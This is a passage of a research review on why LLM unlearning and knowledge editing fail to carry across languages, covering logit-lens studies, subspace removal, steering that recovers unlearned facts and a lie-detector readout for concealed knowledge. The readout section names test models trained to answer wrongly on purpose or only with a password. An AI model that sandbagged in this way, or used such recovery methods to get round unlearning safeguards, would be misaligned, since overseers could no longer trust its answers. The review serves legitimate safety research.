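The researchers gave the model a few French words with their Chinese translations, then another French word to translate. For "fleur", the English word "flower" was more probable in the middle layers, and the Chinese 花 was more probable only in the final layers. On average, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed this pattern, both when translating and when filling in a missing word.

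Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English, work in an abstract concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages. The logit lens can only show words, so it shows the nearest one, which is usually English. This can make it look as if the model translates everything into English and back.

This space seems to be closer to English in some models than in others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the inner layers before the model wrote the word in another language. It appeared most often in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual model in the comparison, and less often in more multilingual models such as Aya-23-35B. Unlearning in English might therefore be less effective in a model like Aya.

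These experiments used ordinary words, but later work found a similar pattern for facts. In one example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a model answering in Chinese had the correct English answer, "Ottawa", in its middle layers but then wrote the Chinese name for Toronto. The paper identifies this late switch into the output language as the main point of failure. *PolyFact* (2026) gives a Spanish example in which "London" ranked high in the later layers but the Spanish "Londres" didn't. Training the model to answer consistently across languages made the Spanish form rise earlier and overtake the English one.

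Other failures happen before the switch. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that the model sometimes formed the correct English answer internally but failed to translate it, and sometimes never formed that answer at all. In the second kind of case, the model apparently failed to retrieve the fact, as we would expect if languages have separate lookup paths. But the result would look the same if the model had no copy of the fact for that language.

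The broader literature is also divided. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reviews evidence that languages partly share mechanisms for meaning and factual recall, and studies that found language-specific neurons and interventions that worked better in some languages than in others. It concludes that the useful question is when each pattern arises.

Most of this work explains why a model fails in another language when it knows the answer in English. A leak after English unlearning is the reverse, because the model answers correctly in Hindi but not in English. If Hindi recall normally passes through an English-like answer in the middle layers, a correct Hindi reply suggests that this answer still forms. Running the logit lens on the unlearned model during the Hindi question would check this with little compute.

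### Removing the shared part and the language-specific part

The logit lens shows what a model computes, but not which weights a fact depends on. Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested for this dependence in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* by removing parts of the weights. They used UNLEARN to find the directions associated with the forget set in each language, then split those directions into a part shared by all languages and a part specific to each.

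Removing the part shared across languages made the model meet the paper's standard for forgetting in every language, and the model kept most of its other abilities. Removing the part specific to one language made the model forget the facts in that language, with a modest loss of general ability there, and caused little or no forgetting in the others.

Removing either the common part or the Hindi part was enough to lose the facts in Hindi, so recall in Hindi seems to need both. This fits a shared store with language-specific connections better than it fits separate stores, because if Hindi had a complete copy of its own, Hindi questions should still work after the common part is removed. The Hindi connection could lie before the store, where the model processes the question, or after it, where the model produces the answer.

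The Hindi part may also contain general knowledge of how to read and write Hindi, because the method finds this part by training on Hindi text. Removing it could then disrupt Hindi answers without removing any particular fact, although the modest loss of general ability suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Bad translations are unlikely to explain the differences between languages, because bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each language and accepted 93% to 99% of them. But in a later paper, Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that their analysis relies on a single unlearning method and on invented facts learned in fine-tuning, and that models may represent facts from pretraining differently.

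### Where unlearning changes the hidden states

Xiang and colleagues looked for the place where unlearning acts. They compared hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, taught and unlearned in English, had four steps:

1. They asked the same question in English and in another language, and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt in every layer. Before unlearning, similarity was high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the end, where the model prepares to write in different languages.
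2. They told the model to answer the foreign-language questions in English. The late drop became much smaller, which suggests that it came from the change of output language.
3. They repeated the comparison after unlearning. The similarity between languages was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers and differed only in the later ones.
4. They compared each question's hidden states before and after unlearning, without changing the language. These also stayed close through about the first two thirds of the layers, then moved apart. Chinese changed somewhat more than the other languages in the earlier layers.

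Results were similar when Chinese was the comparison language. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly affects the layers that produce the answer and leaves the shared space largely intact, as the blocked-output explanation predicts.

However, the researchers caution that high similarity between an English question and its German translation doesn't show that the model has retrieved the answer to either. A model that had never learned about Toland could still recognise that both sentences ask where she was born. Even unrelated questions have high similarity in these models, so the researchers rely on how the curves change.

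Small changes to a hidden state can also matter. Two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.99 look almost identical on a graph, but the part of one that is perpendicular to the other still has √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 14% of its length. A smaller change than that might be enough to remove a person's birthplace.

The researchers also compared three versions of the model: before it learned the TOFU facts, after it learned them, and after unlearning. The unlearned model's hidden states didn't return to where they were before it learned the facts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed or reorganised. But the version that had never seen TOFU is the wrong baseline, because even a model taught only about the other 198 authors would have moved away from it while learning the style and content of thousands of TOFU answers. Comparing the unlearned model with that reference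 model would be a better test.

A more useful result comes from splitting the change that unlearning makes to question i at layer l into two parts:

$$h_{\text{unlearned}}^{(l)}(i) - h_{\text{original}}^{(l)}(i) = g^{(l)} + \varepsilon_i^{(l)}$$

Here g is a shift common to all the questions, and ε is the remaining change for each question. For most languages, g was about the same size in every layer, while ε grew towards the final layers. Chinese was the exception, because its g increased greatly between about layers 8 and 18. So unlearning does change the early and middle layers, but mostly by moving all the questions in the same direction.

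### Correcting the shift while the model runs

If that common shift is what suppresses the facts, subtracting it should bring them back. To avoid supplying the forgotten facts, Xiang and colleagues measured the shift on other authors. They took the original model, made a copy unlearn some authors from the retain set, and recorded the average change in the hidden states at each layer for English questions about those authors. They scaled each average to length 1 to get a direction g, and subtracted it from the hidden states of the model that had unlearned the actual forget set:

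$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} - \alpha\,\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert\, g^{(l)}$$

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. In Qwen, correcting three consecutive middle or later layers each time the model produced a token restored about half of the lost knowledge in English. In Gemma2-9B, correcting seven layers restored about 90%. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

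The English direction also restored facts in the other four languages. A direction measured on Chinese questions worked too, and so did the procedure on Gemma models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. These are the best recovery scores in each case, in percent:

| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, with the direction from Chinese questions | 68 | 50 | 42 | 38 | 56 |
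| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Gemma, NPO | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

If these are the models' scores with the correction, the 81 for Chinese overstates the recovery. Gradient ascent in Chinese had only lowered the Chinese-taught Gemma model's score from 91 to 51, so the model still had much of the knowledge before the correction.

The scores are also upper limits, because the researchers tuned the correction's strength and position on the forget set itself. Choosing among even 300 settings adds only about 8 bits of information, too little to have supplied the facts, but it favours settings that happen to work well on those questions. Tuning on the other authors and then testing the forget set once would give a fairer estimate.

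A second missing control is the reference model, which never saw the forgotten authors. A correction that counteracts "I don't know" replies will make any model guess more often, and some guesses will be right. Guessing is unlikely to account for most of the recovery, since the scoring requires the reply and the correct answer to imply each other. Applying the same correction to the reference model would show how much of the recovery comes from guessing.

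This result is strong evidence that the recovered facts were still in the unlearned model's weights. It isn't a practical attack, because calculating the direction requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the facts directly.

The recovery is weaker evidence about what was blocking the facts. A constant shift in the middle layers could stop a question from reaching the stored fact, and subtracting the shift would then repair the lookup. A correction in the last few layers comes too late to repair the lookup, so its success would suggest that the output was blocked instead. The recovery in later layers supports this explanation, but a test limited to the last two or three layers would be more convincing.

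Half of Qwen's lost knowledge didn't return, and the experiment can't show whether unlearning removed that half. The correction reverses only the shift common to all questions. The question-specific changes remain and may be enough to keep some answers hidden.

### A readout that finds nothing after RMU

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a method for detecting knowledge that a model conceals. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to it. The version for language models uses multiple-choice questions and takes the hidden state x at the last token of each option. For a set K of questions that the model can answer, it averages the difference between the correct option c and the k − 1 wrong ones:

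$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c}x_{q,j}\Big)$$

On a new question, the readout picks the option whose hidden state has the largest projection onto w. Its accuracy measures how often the hidden states distinguish the right answer, regardless of what the model writes. The baseline is the readout's accuracy on questions about facts the model hasn't learned, and it is used in much the same way as a reference model's score.

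The model seems to use the signal when choosing its answer. When Dingeto added w to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and fell towards the baseline near the output, so the readout is well suited to testing whether an answer survives in the middle layers.

| Model | Recognition | Baseline |
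|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained to answer wrongly on purpose | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma that answers properly only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma with circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts harmful replies | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Before RMU, recognition in Gemma was 0.85. The readout therefore worked despite every kind of concealment in the table but detected almost nothing after unlearning, which Dingeto interprets as erasure. Residual access, the share of the original advantage that remained, was (0.39 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 8%. This estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.30 to 0.49, and the upper end would put residual access at 28%.

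The low score has another possible explanation. The readout compares hidden states, which RMU scrambles. If RMU does this whenever a question concerns biology or hacking, the readout will fail even if the weights still contain the answers. Dingeto notes that the method can only read intact representations. Circuit-breaking also acts on hidden states, yet recognition stayed at 0.90, which partly answers this objection. But RMU may scramble hidden states more thoroughly.

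Some of the drop was probably general damage to the model. After RMU targeted only cybersecurity, recognition on that subject fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. The ready-made Qwen models had also lost more knowledge than intended, so the cleanest evidence comes from a single Gemma run.

Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. This definition doesn't require the knowledge to be removed from the weights, so light retraining may still bring some of it back, as it has after RMU in other experiments.

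Other experiments suggest that RMU often fails even this narrower standard. A question in another language is still a prompt, and in Skow and colleagues' tests, RMU left more knowledge accessible in other languages than SimNPO or gradient difference did. Indirect questions about the Challenger disaster also retrieved information after RMU. These tests used different models and facts, so they don't directly refute the Gemma result, but they show that a fact can remain retrievable through one form of a question after RMU has blocked another.

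The NPO results conflict more sharply. Recognition in Qwen was close to the baseline after NPO, whereas Xiang and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge that NPO had suppressed in Gemma. The difference could come from the model, how much the unlearning damaged it, or the size of the target (a whole field of biology in one case, two invented authors in the other). Applying Xiang and colleagues' correction before running the readout would show whether a common shift was keeping the readout from detecting the answers.

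### Measuring knowledge of a subject without asking for an answer

A readout that looks for one particular answer could miss knowledge stored in another form. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to measure whether a model knows a subject at all. They took the hidden state h for a question q that names the subject and subtracted the average for K versions a with a substitute name:

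$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\big(a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

This should cancel the wording of the question and leave the effect of the name. The researchers expected these differences to point in similar directions for a familiar subject and to scatter for an unknown one. One of their measures averages the differences within batches of questions, scales the averages to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between them. If c̄ is the mean cosine similarity between batches, the score is

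$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

D is 0 when all the batches point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles on average. Across ten models, D averaged 1.2 higher for TOFU authors, whom the models had never encountered, than for Harry Potter.

However, this comparison is flawed because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since the dataset has only 20 questions for each. Different names would push the hidden states in different directions even if the model had learned the facts about all the authors well. Training a model on the TOFU facts and measuring its hidden states on the same questions would separate the effect of knowledge from that of the number of subjects.

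The researchers then used five methods to make three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Gradient ascent reduced one Llama-3-8B model's word overlap with the correct answers to zero but left its scatter almost unchanged. RMU changed the scatter more noticeably, but the researchers did not think it had erased the knowledge. They conclude that even methods that act directly on hidden states do not fully delete what a model knows.

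The scores don't yet provide a simple test for suppressed knowledge. When the attack placed examples in the prompt, greater scatter correlated with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.51), but that attack recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the correlation reflects very small differences. For attacks that modified the hidden states, a related measure of scatter correlated with more recovery (0.48). High scatter could therefore suggest that knowledge is either harder or easier to recover, depending on the attack. RMU could also distort the measure, because it pushes hidden states for every question on the forget topic towards one direction, which could make them look coherent for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

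The disagreement with Dingeto is smaller than it first appears, because a model can recognise that a question is about Harry Potter without retrieving the answer. If unlearning had disrupted this retrieval, we would expect the response to the name to survive and the response to the answer to be missing. But Peleg and colleagues used only English questions, so their results don't show whether the same subject remains accessible in other languages.

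### Which explanations survive

The evidence fits poorly with the idea that a model stores facts completely separately for each language. Models taught a fact in one language can often state it in another, and unlearning in English can suppress facts that a model learned only in Turkish. When Lizzo and Heck removed the common part, this also affected every language. A model may still have partly separate stores for facts it learned in several languages, since those facts survive unlearning in one language much better than facts it learned in only one.

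A blocked output best explains much of what DPO suppressed in Xiang and colleagues' models, and perhaps what gradient ascent and NPO suppressed too. In the models taught in all five languages, unlearning in English barely affected Chinese, so whatever activates the block must depend on the language. The block itself could still work in much the same way in every language, which would explain why a correction measured in English helps in Chinese.

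The experiment with two Hindi scripts limits this explanation further. Skow and colleagues kept the answers in native script throughout, so a block on the answer's words would have suppressed the facts whichever script the question used. Instead, unlearning carried over only weakly between scripts. The difference must come from how the model processes the question, either because the two scripts have separate lookup paths or because the romanized text activates a block.

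Separate lookup paths best explain the results for RMU. The answer is missing from the middle layers when the question is asked in the form used for unlearning, but asking in another language, asking indirectly or lightly retraining the model can recover the knowledge. However, these results come from different models, and nobody seems to have run Dingeto's readout on an RMU model using a language that still recovers the knowledge.

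### An experiment to separate them

One experiment could test all three explanations on the same facts. Researchers would teach a model about invented authors, some in English only and others in both English and German, then use English questions to make it unlearn half of each group. German is a practical choice because Gemma could answer most German questions after learning the facts in English alone. The researchers would run DPO and RMU separately, with a matched stopping rule, and study the facts that still leak in German.

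The first step is to ask for these facts in English and run a readout on the middle layers, using retained authors to set it up. The German version of each question serves as a control because the model still answers it correctly. If the readout doesn't detect the answer in German, it isn't sensitive enough to show that the answer is missing in English.

If the answer is missing in English, the researchers would retrain the model in English on half of the forgotten authors and ask it about the other half. Because the authors are invented and unrelated, the retraining can't teach the model the missing facts about the other half, but it may restore the model's ability to recall them when asked in English.

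| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The readout finds the answer during the English question | Blocked output |
| The readout finds nothing, but retraining on other authors brings the answer back in English | Separate lookup paths |
| The readout finds nothing, retraining doesn't help, and only facts taught in German as well still leak | Separate stores |

The last result would be the least certain, because unlearning might have damaged a path specific to one author's name, and retraining on other authors wouldn't repair it. If facts taught only in English still leaked in German, that would be evidence against separate stores, since the model never had German text to form a second copy from. The reference model should go through the same retraining to show how many of the recovered answers are guesses.

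## What failures of multilingual knowledge editing add

Another way to test whether languages share a stored fact is to change it in one language and ask for it in another, as researchers do in studies of knowledge editing. Knowledge editing changes one stored fact through a small, targeted change to a model's weights, usually to keep the model up to date. The edits often fail to reach other languages. This suggests that unlearning may fail there too, but most of the tests check only whether the model gives the new answer, and a developer who wants to remove a fact needs to know whether the model still gives the old one.

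### How an edit finds its fact

The best-known methods are called locate-then-edit because they came out of a search for where a model recalls facts. To develop ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), researchers scrambled a model's internal signals for a name such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored them a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the answer "Paris". The search pointed to the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the name.

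In each of these layers, a weight matrix W turns an input vector, called the key, into an output vector, called the value. When the model has read "Mira Toland" but not yet "was born in", it can't know which fact the sentence needs, so the value carries several facts about her and later layers pick one out. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, explains the edit itself in three steps. To move Toland's birthplace from Tartu to Riga, ROME would:

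1. run the sentence after 50 different openings and average the keys at the last token of her name, which gives k;
2. search for a value v* that makes the model continue with "Riga";
3. change W so that k produces v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution, which Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, use to work out what happens in other languages:

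$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad r = v^* - Wk$$

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and r is the change the edit makes to Toland's value. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a restriction that protects existing knowledge.

A Hindi question about Toland produces a different key, k′. Multiplying it by ΔW shows how much of the edit the question receives:

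$$\Delta W\,k' = \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

α is 1 when the two keys are the same, so the whole change carries over, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Her name in Hindi script shares no tokens with "Mira Toland", so we would expect a low α. Verma and colleagues found this in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the average α after edits in English was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. A Hindi question therefore received, on average, about a fortieth of the change.

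The same thing can happen within English. Thibodeau edited a model to change the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model then output "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still output "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

### "Cheese", "fromage" and the capital of France

Thibodeau also edited a model's stored fact about what cheese is made from, replacing cow's milk with cow dung, and found that the edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. This is weak evidence about multilingual models, because most of the tests used GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English text and may never have linked the two words.

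Edits of this kind affected some other cheeses, such as cheddar and feta. The probability of "milk" fell for every cheese word in the comparison, by a factor of about 3,400 for "cheese". But after the "cheese" edit, "milk" was still more likely than the new answer for the other cheese words, so a test that checked only the most likely answer would have missed the drop for those words.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared its direction with the updates for other sentences, including translations. The similarity was 54% for the German translation, 48% for Spanish, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. They conclude that transfer is substantial only between languages with similar words, such as German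 "ist" and Spanish "es" for "is".

Their other comparisons make that explanation doubtful. The English sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" scored 84%, so a different fact in the same wording overlapped more than the same fact in German. Much of the German figure may therefore come from the form of the sentence. The Portuguese sentence contains both "capital" and "Paris", spelled as in English, but scored lower than "Salt contains sodium", at 10%. The example also covers only one fact, and the researchers measured how similar the updates were, not whether the model forgot anything in German.

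### Edited in English, asked in another language

Larger benchmarks confirm that new answers transfer poorly between languages, though they define success in different ways. In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) translated 1,037 test questions from English into Chinese and required the exact new answer. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) had models label statements as supported or refuted, then reversed a label in one language and checked the label in five others. They used MEND, in which a second network turns an ordinary training update into a targeted edit. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese first, to avoid the English bias of translated benchmarks. The table shows some of these results beside Verma and colleagues' results with AlphaEdit. All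 the edits shown were made in English, and the scores are percentages.

| Model and method | What counts as success | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, ROME | Exact new answer to a reworded question | 87.9 | Chinese 6.8 |
| mBERT, MEND on early layers | The new label, out of two | 91.8 | French 87.5, Hindi 58.9, Gujarati 52.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | Tokens of the new answer predicted correctly | 75.5 | Chinese 44.4 |
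| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | New answer more likely than the old one | 97.0 | German 89.6, Hindi 58.7, Chinese 57.9, Urdu 54.1 |

Only the first row has a floor near zero. In the second, a model that can't read Gujarati would score about 50% by guessing. The 44.4% in the third row is probably a floor too. Another editing method, PMET, scored 43.2% in Chinese after English edits and 41.8% after Chinese ones, so a model apparently gets more than 40% of the Chinese tokens right whether or not an edit works in Chinese. The floor in English seems to be about 20%, and MEMIT scored about the same in English after Chinese edits. There is hardly any sign of transfer between English and Chinese in either direction.

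Verma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi that documents the same gap, but there are exceptions. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can spread to languages that the edits never used. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) found that editing networks trained in one language transferred only partly, but did much better after training across languages.

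Shared spelling can't explain all the transfer. When Beniwal and colleagues edited mBERT's middle layers in Hindi, the new label appeared in 86.5% of cases in Gujarati and 87.8% in Bengali, but only 59.9% in English. Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali are related, but each has its own script.

### A missing new answer is not a surviving old one

Suppose an English edit changes Toland's birthplace in a model from Tartu to Riga, and the model then answers "Pune" when asked about it in Hindi. An accuracy score for the new answer would count both "Pune" and "Tartu" as failed edits. For unlearning, "Tartu" would be a leak, while "Pune" suggests that the English edit disrupted the old fact in Hindi without installing the new one.

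This affects what we can conclude from *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024), which used edits to test whether languages share stored facts. The researchers edited models to give plausible wrong answers in one of 13 languages and counted how often the same wrong answer appeared in the others. In the multilingual model BLOOM, it appeared in a language with a different script only 8.4% of the time on average. Yet when BLOOM knew a fact in one language, it also knew it in a language with a different script 36% of the time. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that giving consistent answers doesn't require shared storage. Their results correlated strongly across three editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of all the middle layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on ROME. But they count every reply other than the new answer as evidence of separate storage,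 even if the model no longer gives the old answer.

Wang and colleagues' results with in-context editing make it unlikely that an inability to express the new answer fully explains the failures. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with some examples. With the fact supplied in English, Baichuan2-7B gave the exact new answer to 95.9% of reworded Chinese questions, compared with 7.5% after a ROME edit. The model could evidently read the questions and write the answers, although translating an answer from the prompt is easier than recalling it from the weights.

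Expression does cause some failures. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested in-context editing in 53 languages and found that models did worse in languages with non-Latin scripts, partly because they replied in the wrong language. These tests changed no weights, so the failures can't show where a model stores facts. ROME may add to the problem, since it chooses v* to produce the English word "Riga". If the model answers a Hindi question with that word, exact-match scoring against the Hindi answer marks it wrong.

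The opposite mistake is also possible, because an edit can add a new answer without removing the old one. After Thibodeau edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model did so when prompts began with the tower, but it still placed the tower in Paris when given a prompt about Paris.

### Tests that include the old answer

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a test more relevant to unlearning. They used ROME to edit six facts in BLOOM-3b in English, then compared the model's scores for the old and new answers in five languages. The table shows the old answer's share of the combined score before and after three of the edits.

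| Asked in | Steve Jobs worked for Apple (new: Microsoft) | IBM created IBM Connections (new: Adobe) | Intel made Sandy Bridge (new: Samsung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 → 0.19 | 0.93 → 0.38 | 0.99 → 0.40 |
| Spanish | 0.93 → 0.12 | 0.96 → 0.36 | 0.98 → 0.22 |
| Vietnamese | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.31 | 0.99 → 0.09 |
| Hungarian | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.60 |
| Greek | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.55 |

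In Hungarian and Greek, the model still preferred the old answer after every edit. The other three facts followed the same pattern. This is better evidence that the old answer survived than a low score for the new answer, but the old answer's share of the two answers' combined probability can't show how far its own probability fell. If the old answer's probability dropped from 60% to 6% and the new one's from 3% to 0.3%, the old answer's share would stay at 0.95. BLOOM's developers also didn't include Hungarian or Greek among its training languages, so the contrast between languages may reflect how well the model knows each one.

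Qi and colleagues chose names that consist of the same tokens in all five languages, so the lookup-key explanation does not easily account for the result. BLOOM processes text from left to right, so its key for "Steve Jobs" depends only on the name and the text before it. In a translation that also begins with the name, the key would be the same as in English, and nearly the whole edit would carry over. If the model still ranks "Apple" above the new answer there, either another part of the network supplies the old answer, or the new value still contains it in a form that the model can use when asked in Hungarian.

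Verma and colleagues' measure also compares how likely the old and new answers are. After AlphaEdit edits in English, the old answer was still at least as likely as the new one in about 41% of Hindi cases. However, if the model had never known the old answer in Hindi, the two might have been about equally likely from the start, and the score would be near 50% without any edit. The measure is also hard to interpret in their ROME results on the same dataset, where edits made in English succeeded 50.8% of the time in English and 72.6% in German. Scores from before the edits would help show how much of the German figure reflects transfer.

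### Which part of the failure matters for unlearning

Verma and colleagues' mathematics helps to separate the part of the problem that unlearning shares from the part that is peculiar to editing. Let r′ be the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would produce. The English edit delivers αr instead, and the gap between them splits in two:

$$\frac{\lVert r' - \alpha r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r'_{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

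The first term measures the mismatch in size between α and γ, the amount of r that the Hindi edit needs. The second measures the mismatch in direction, since r′⊥ is the part of the Hindi edit at right angles to the English one. With the average Hindi values for ROME, the sum is roughly (0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901² = 0.04 + 0.81, so direction accounts for about 95% of the gap. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact still left most of the mismatch in direction.

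The direction of the change is crucial for editing, because the change has to produce "Riga" in Hindi. Unlearning only has to stop "Tartu", and a push in many other directions might do that. RMU, for example, pushes hidden states in a random direction. The main obstacle to editing across languages may therefore matter little for unlearning. The low α matters more. If almost none of the change reaches the Hindi key, that layer still returns nearly the same value for Toland, including whatever it contributed to the old answer.

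Verma and colleagues then trained the model to give translated facts similar internal representations. In Hindi, this raised α from 0.025 to 0.618 but raised the success rate of ROME edits only from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose by 12.5 points in Urdu and 5.9 in Chinese, and fell by 11.5 in German. Accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual reasoning test, dropped by 4 to 8 points. These results are disappointing for editing, but the training might work better for unlearning, because much more of the English change now reaches Hindi questions. Measuring the old answer's own probability in Hindi before and after an edit would test this.

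Even a low α is only a rough guide to unlearning, because gradient ascent and similar methods can change many layers and aren't limited to the key for one name. Verma and colleagues caution that the layer an editor changes isn't necessarily where the model retrieves the fact, and that their results don't rule out shared representations. Xiang and colleagues tested unlearning directly, and found that unlearning in English more than halved their Turkish-taught model's Turkish score. An editing test that only looked for a new answer in Turkish could have missed that loss.

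## Unlearning in several languages at once

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn Mira Toland's birthplace in English, but the model still gives it in Hindi. The developer can translate the forget set into more languages, change the training objective, train only certain layers, or remove parts of the weights directly. Translation is the simplest option because it works with any unlearning method, but choosing the wrong languages can make leaks worse.

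### Which languages the forget set needs

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, tested this with false news. They took 100 news stories, invented a false detail for each, and had GPT-4o write 10,000 true articles and 2,000 false ones. They then trained nine copies of Llama-3-8B on the true articles in English and the false ones in a single language, which was different for each copy and usually not English. This simulated a developer whose filters had caught false text only in English. They asked every copy 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages.

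They then tried to remove the false details with gradient difference, using newly written articles. The table shows how the number of replies containing a false detail changed when the model had learned those details in a language other than English.

| Forget articles in | English questions | Questions in the false articles' language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
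|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| The false articles' language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | Rise | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the false articles' language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

The best single language for unlearning depended on the language of the question. Lu and Koehn attribute this to the language the model replied in before unlearning. When asked in a high-resource language, the model mostly replied in English or in that same language, which suggests that it was using knowledge it had transferred from the false articles. But when asked in a low-resource language, it often replied in the language of the false articles.

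Some of the 84% drop may be general damage to the model. On maths and science questions in seven languages, a chat-tuned version had an average accuracy of 0.71 before unlearning, 0.64 after English-only unlearning and 0.41 after unlearning in the false articles' language, which lowered accuracy in Urdu from 0.64 to 0.26. The half-and-half mixture kept the average at 0.71. It used the same number of forget articles as the single-language versions, so its advantage doesn't come from extra data.

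Unlearning in one language was an unreliable substitute for unlearning in another from the same family. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false replies to German questions, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 to Urdu questions. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in speech but use different scripts, so the result fits the script effects in other experiments.

A developer who doesn't know which language a model learned a text in can look for the language in which the text has unusually low perplexity. After training on false articles in Armenian, the model had a perplexity of 1.09 on those articles and about 3 to 9 on versions in other languages. The original Llama model had a perplexity of 3.43 on the Armenian version. A fact that appeared only a few times in the training data would probably leave a much weaker signal than 2,000 articles.

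### What later work confirms

Later experiments also show that unlearning in English alone is not enough when a model has learned the facts in several languages. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school chemistry questions in seven languages. Gradient ascent in English lowered the model's English score from 86% to 28%, but it still scored 43% to 55% in the other six languages. Gradient ascent in Hindi lowered the Hindi score from 64% to 2% and did not change the scores in the other languages.

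Lu and Koehn conclude that leaks rose after unlearning in 20 languages because unlearning pushed the false details into the remaining languages, but this explanation has less support. Hwang and colleagues did see an answer change language in one example from μ²-Bench. They asked an unlearned model a question in English whose answer was "wolves", and the most likely next word had become "lobos", the Spanish equivalent. But a reply changing language doesn't make the fact leak more often. The retain articles covered the same 100 stories, so training on them may have made the model more likely to write about those stories in general. Repeating the retain training without any forget articles would test this.

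Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in more languages usually helped. They applied the subspace method UNLEARN in all their languages except one, then tested the model in that one. Llama 4 reached a forget quality of 0.123 in Hindi, just above the 0.1 that counts as success, whereas unlearning in any other single language had left it at 0.085 or below. But Aya 23 scored higher on Spanish questions after unlearning in English alone (0.248) than after unlearning in all the languages except Spanish (0.165). Both scores pass, and the difference between two p-values of this size is weak evidence about which model forgot more.

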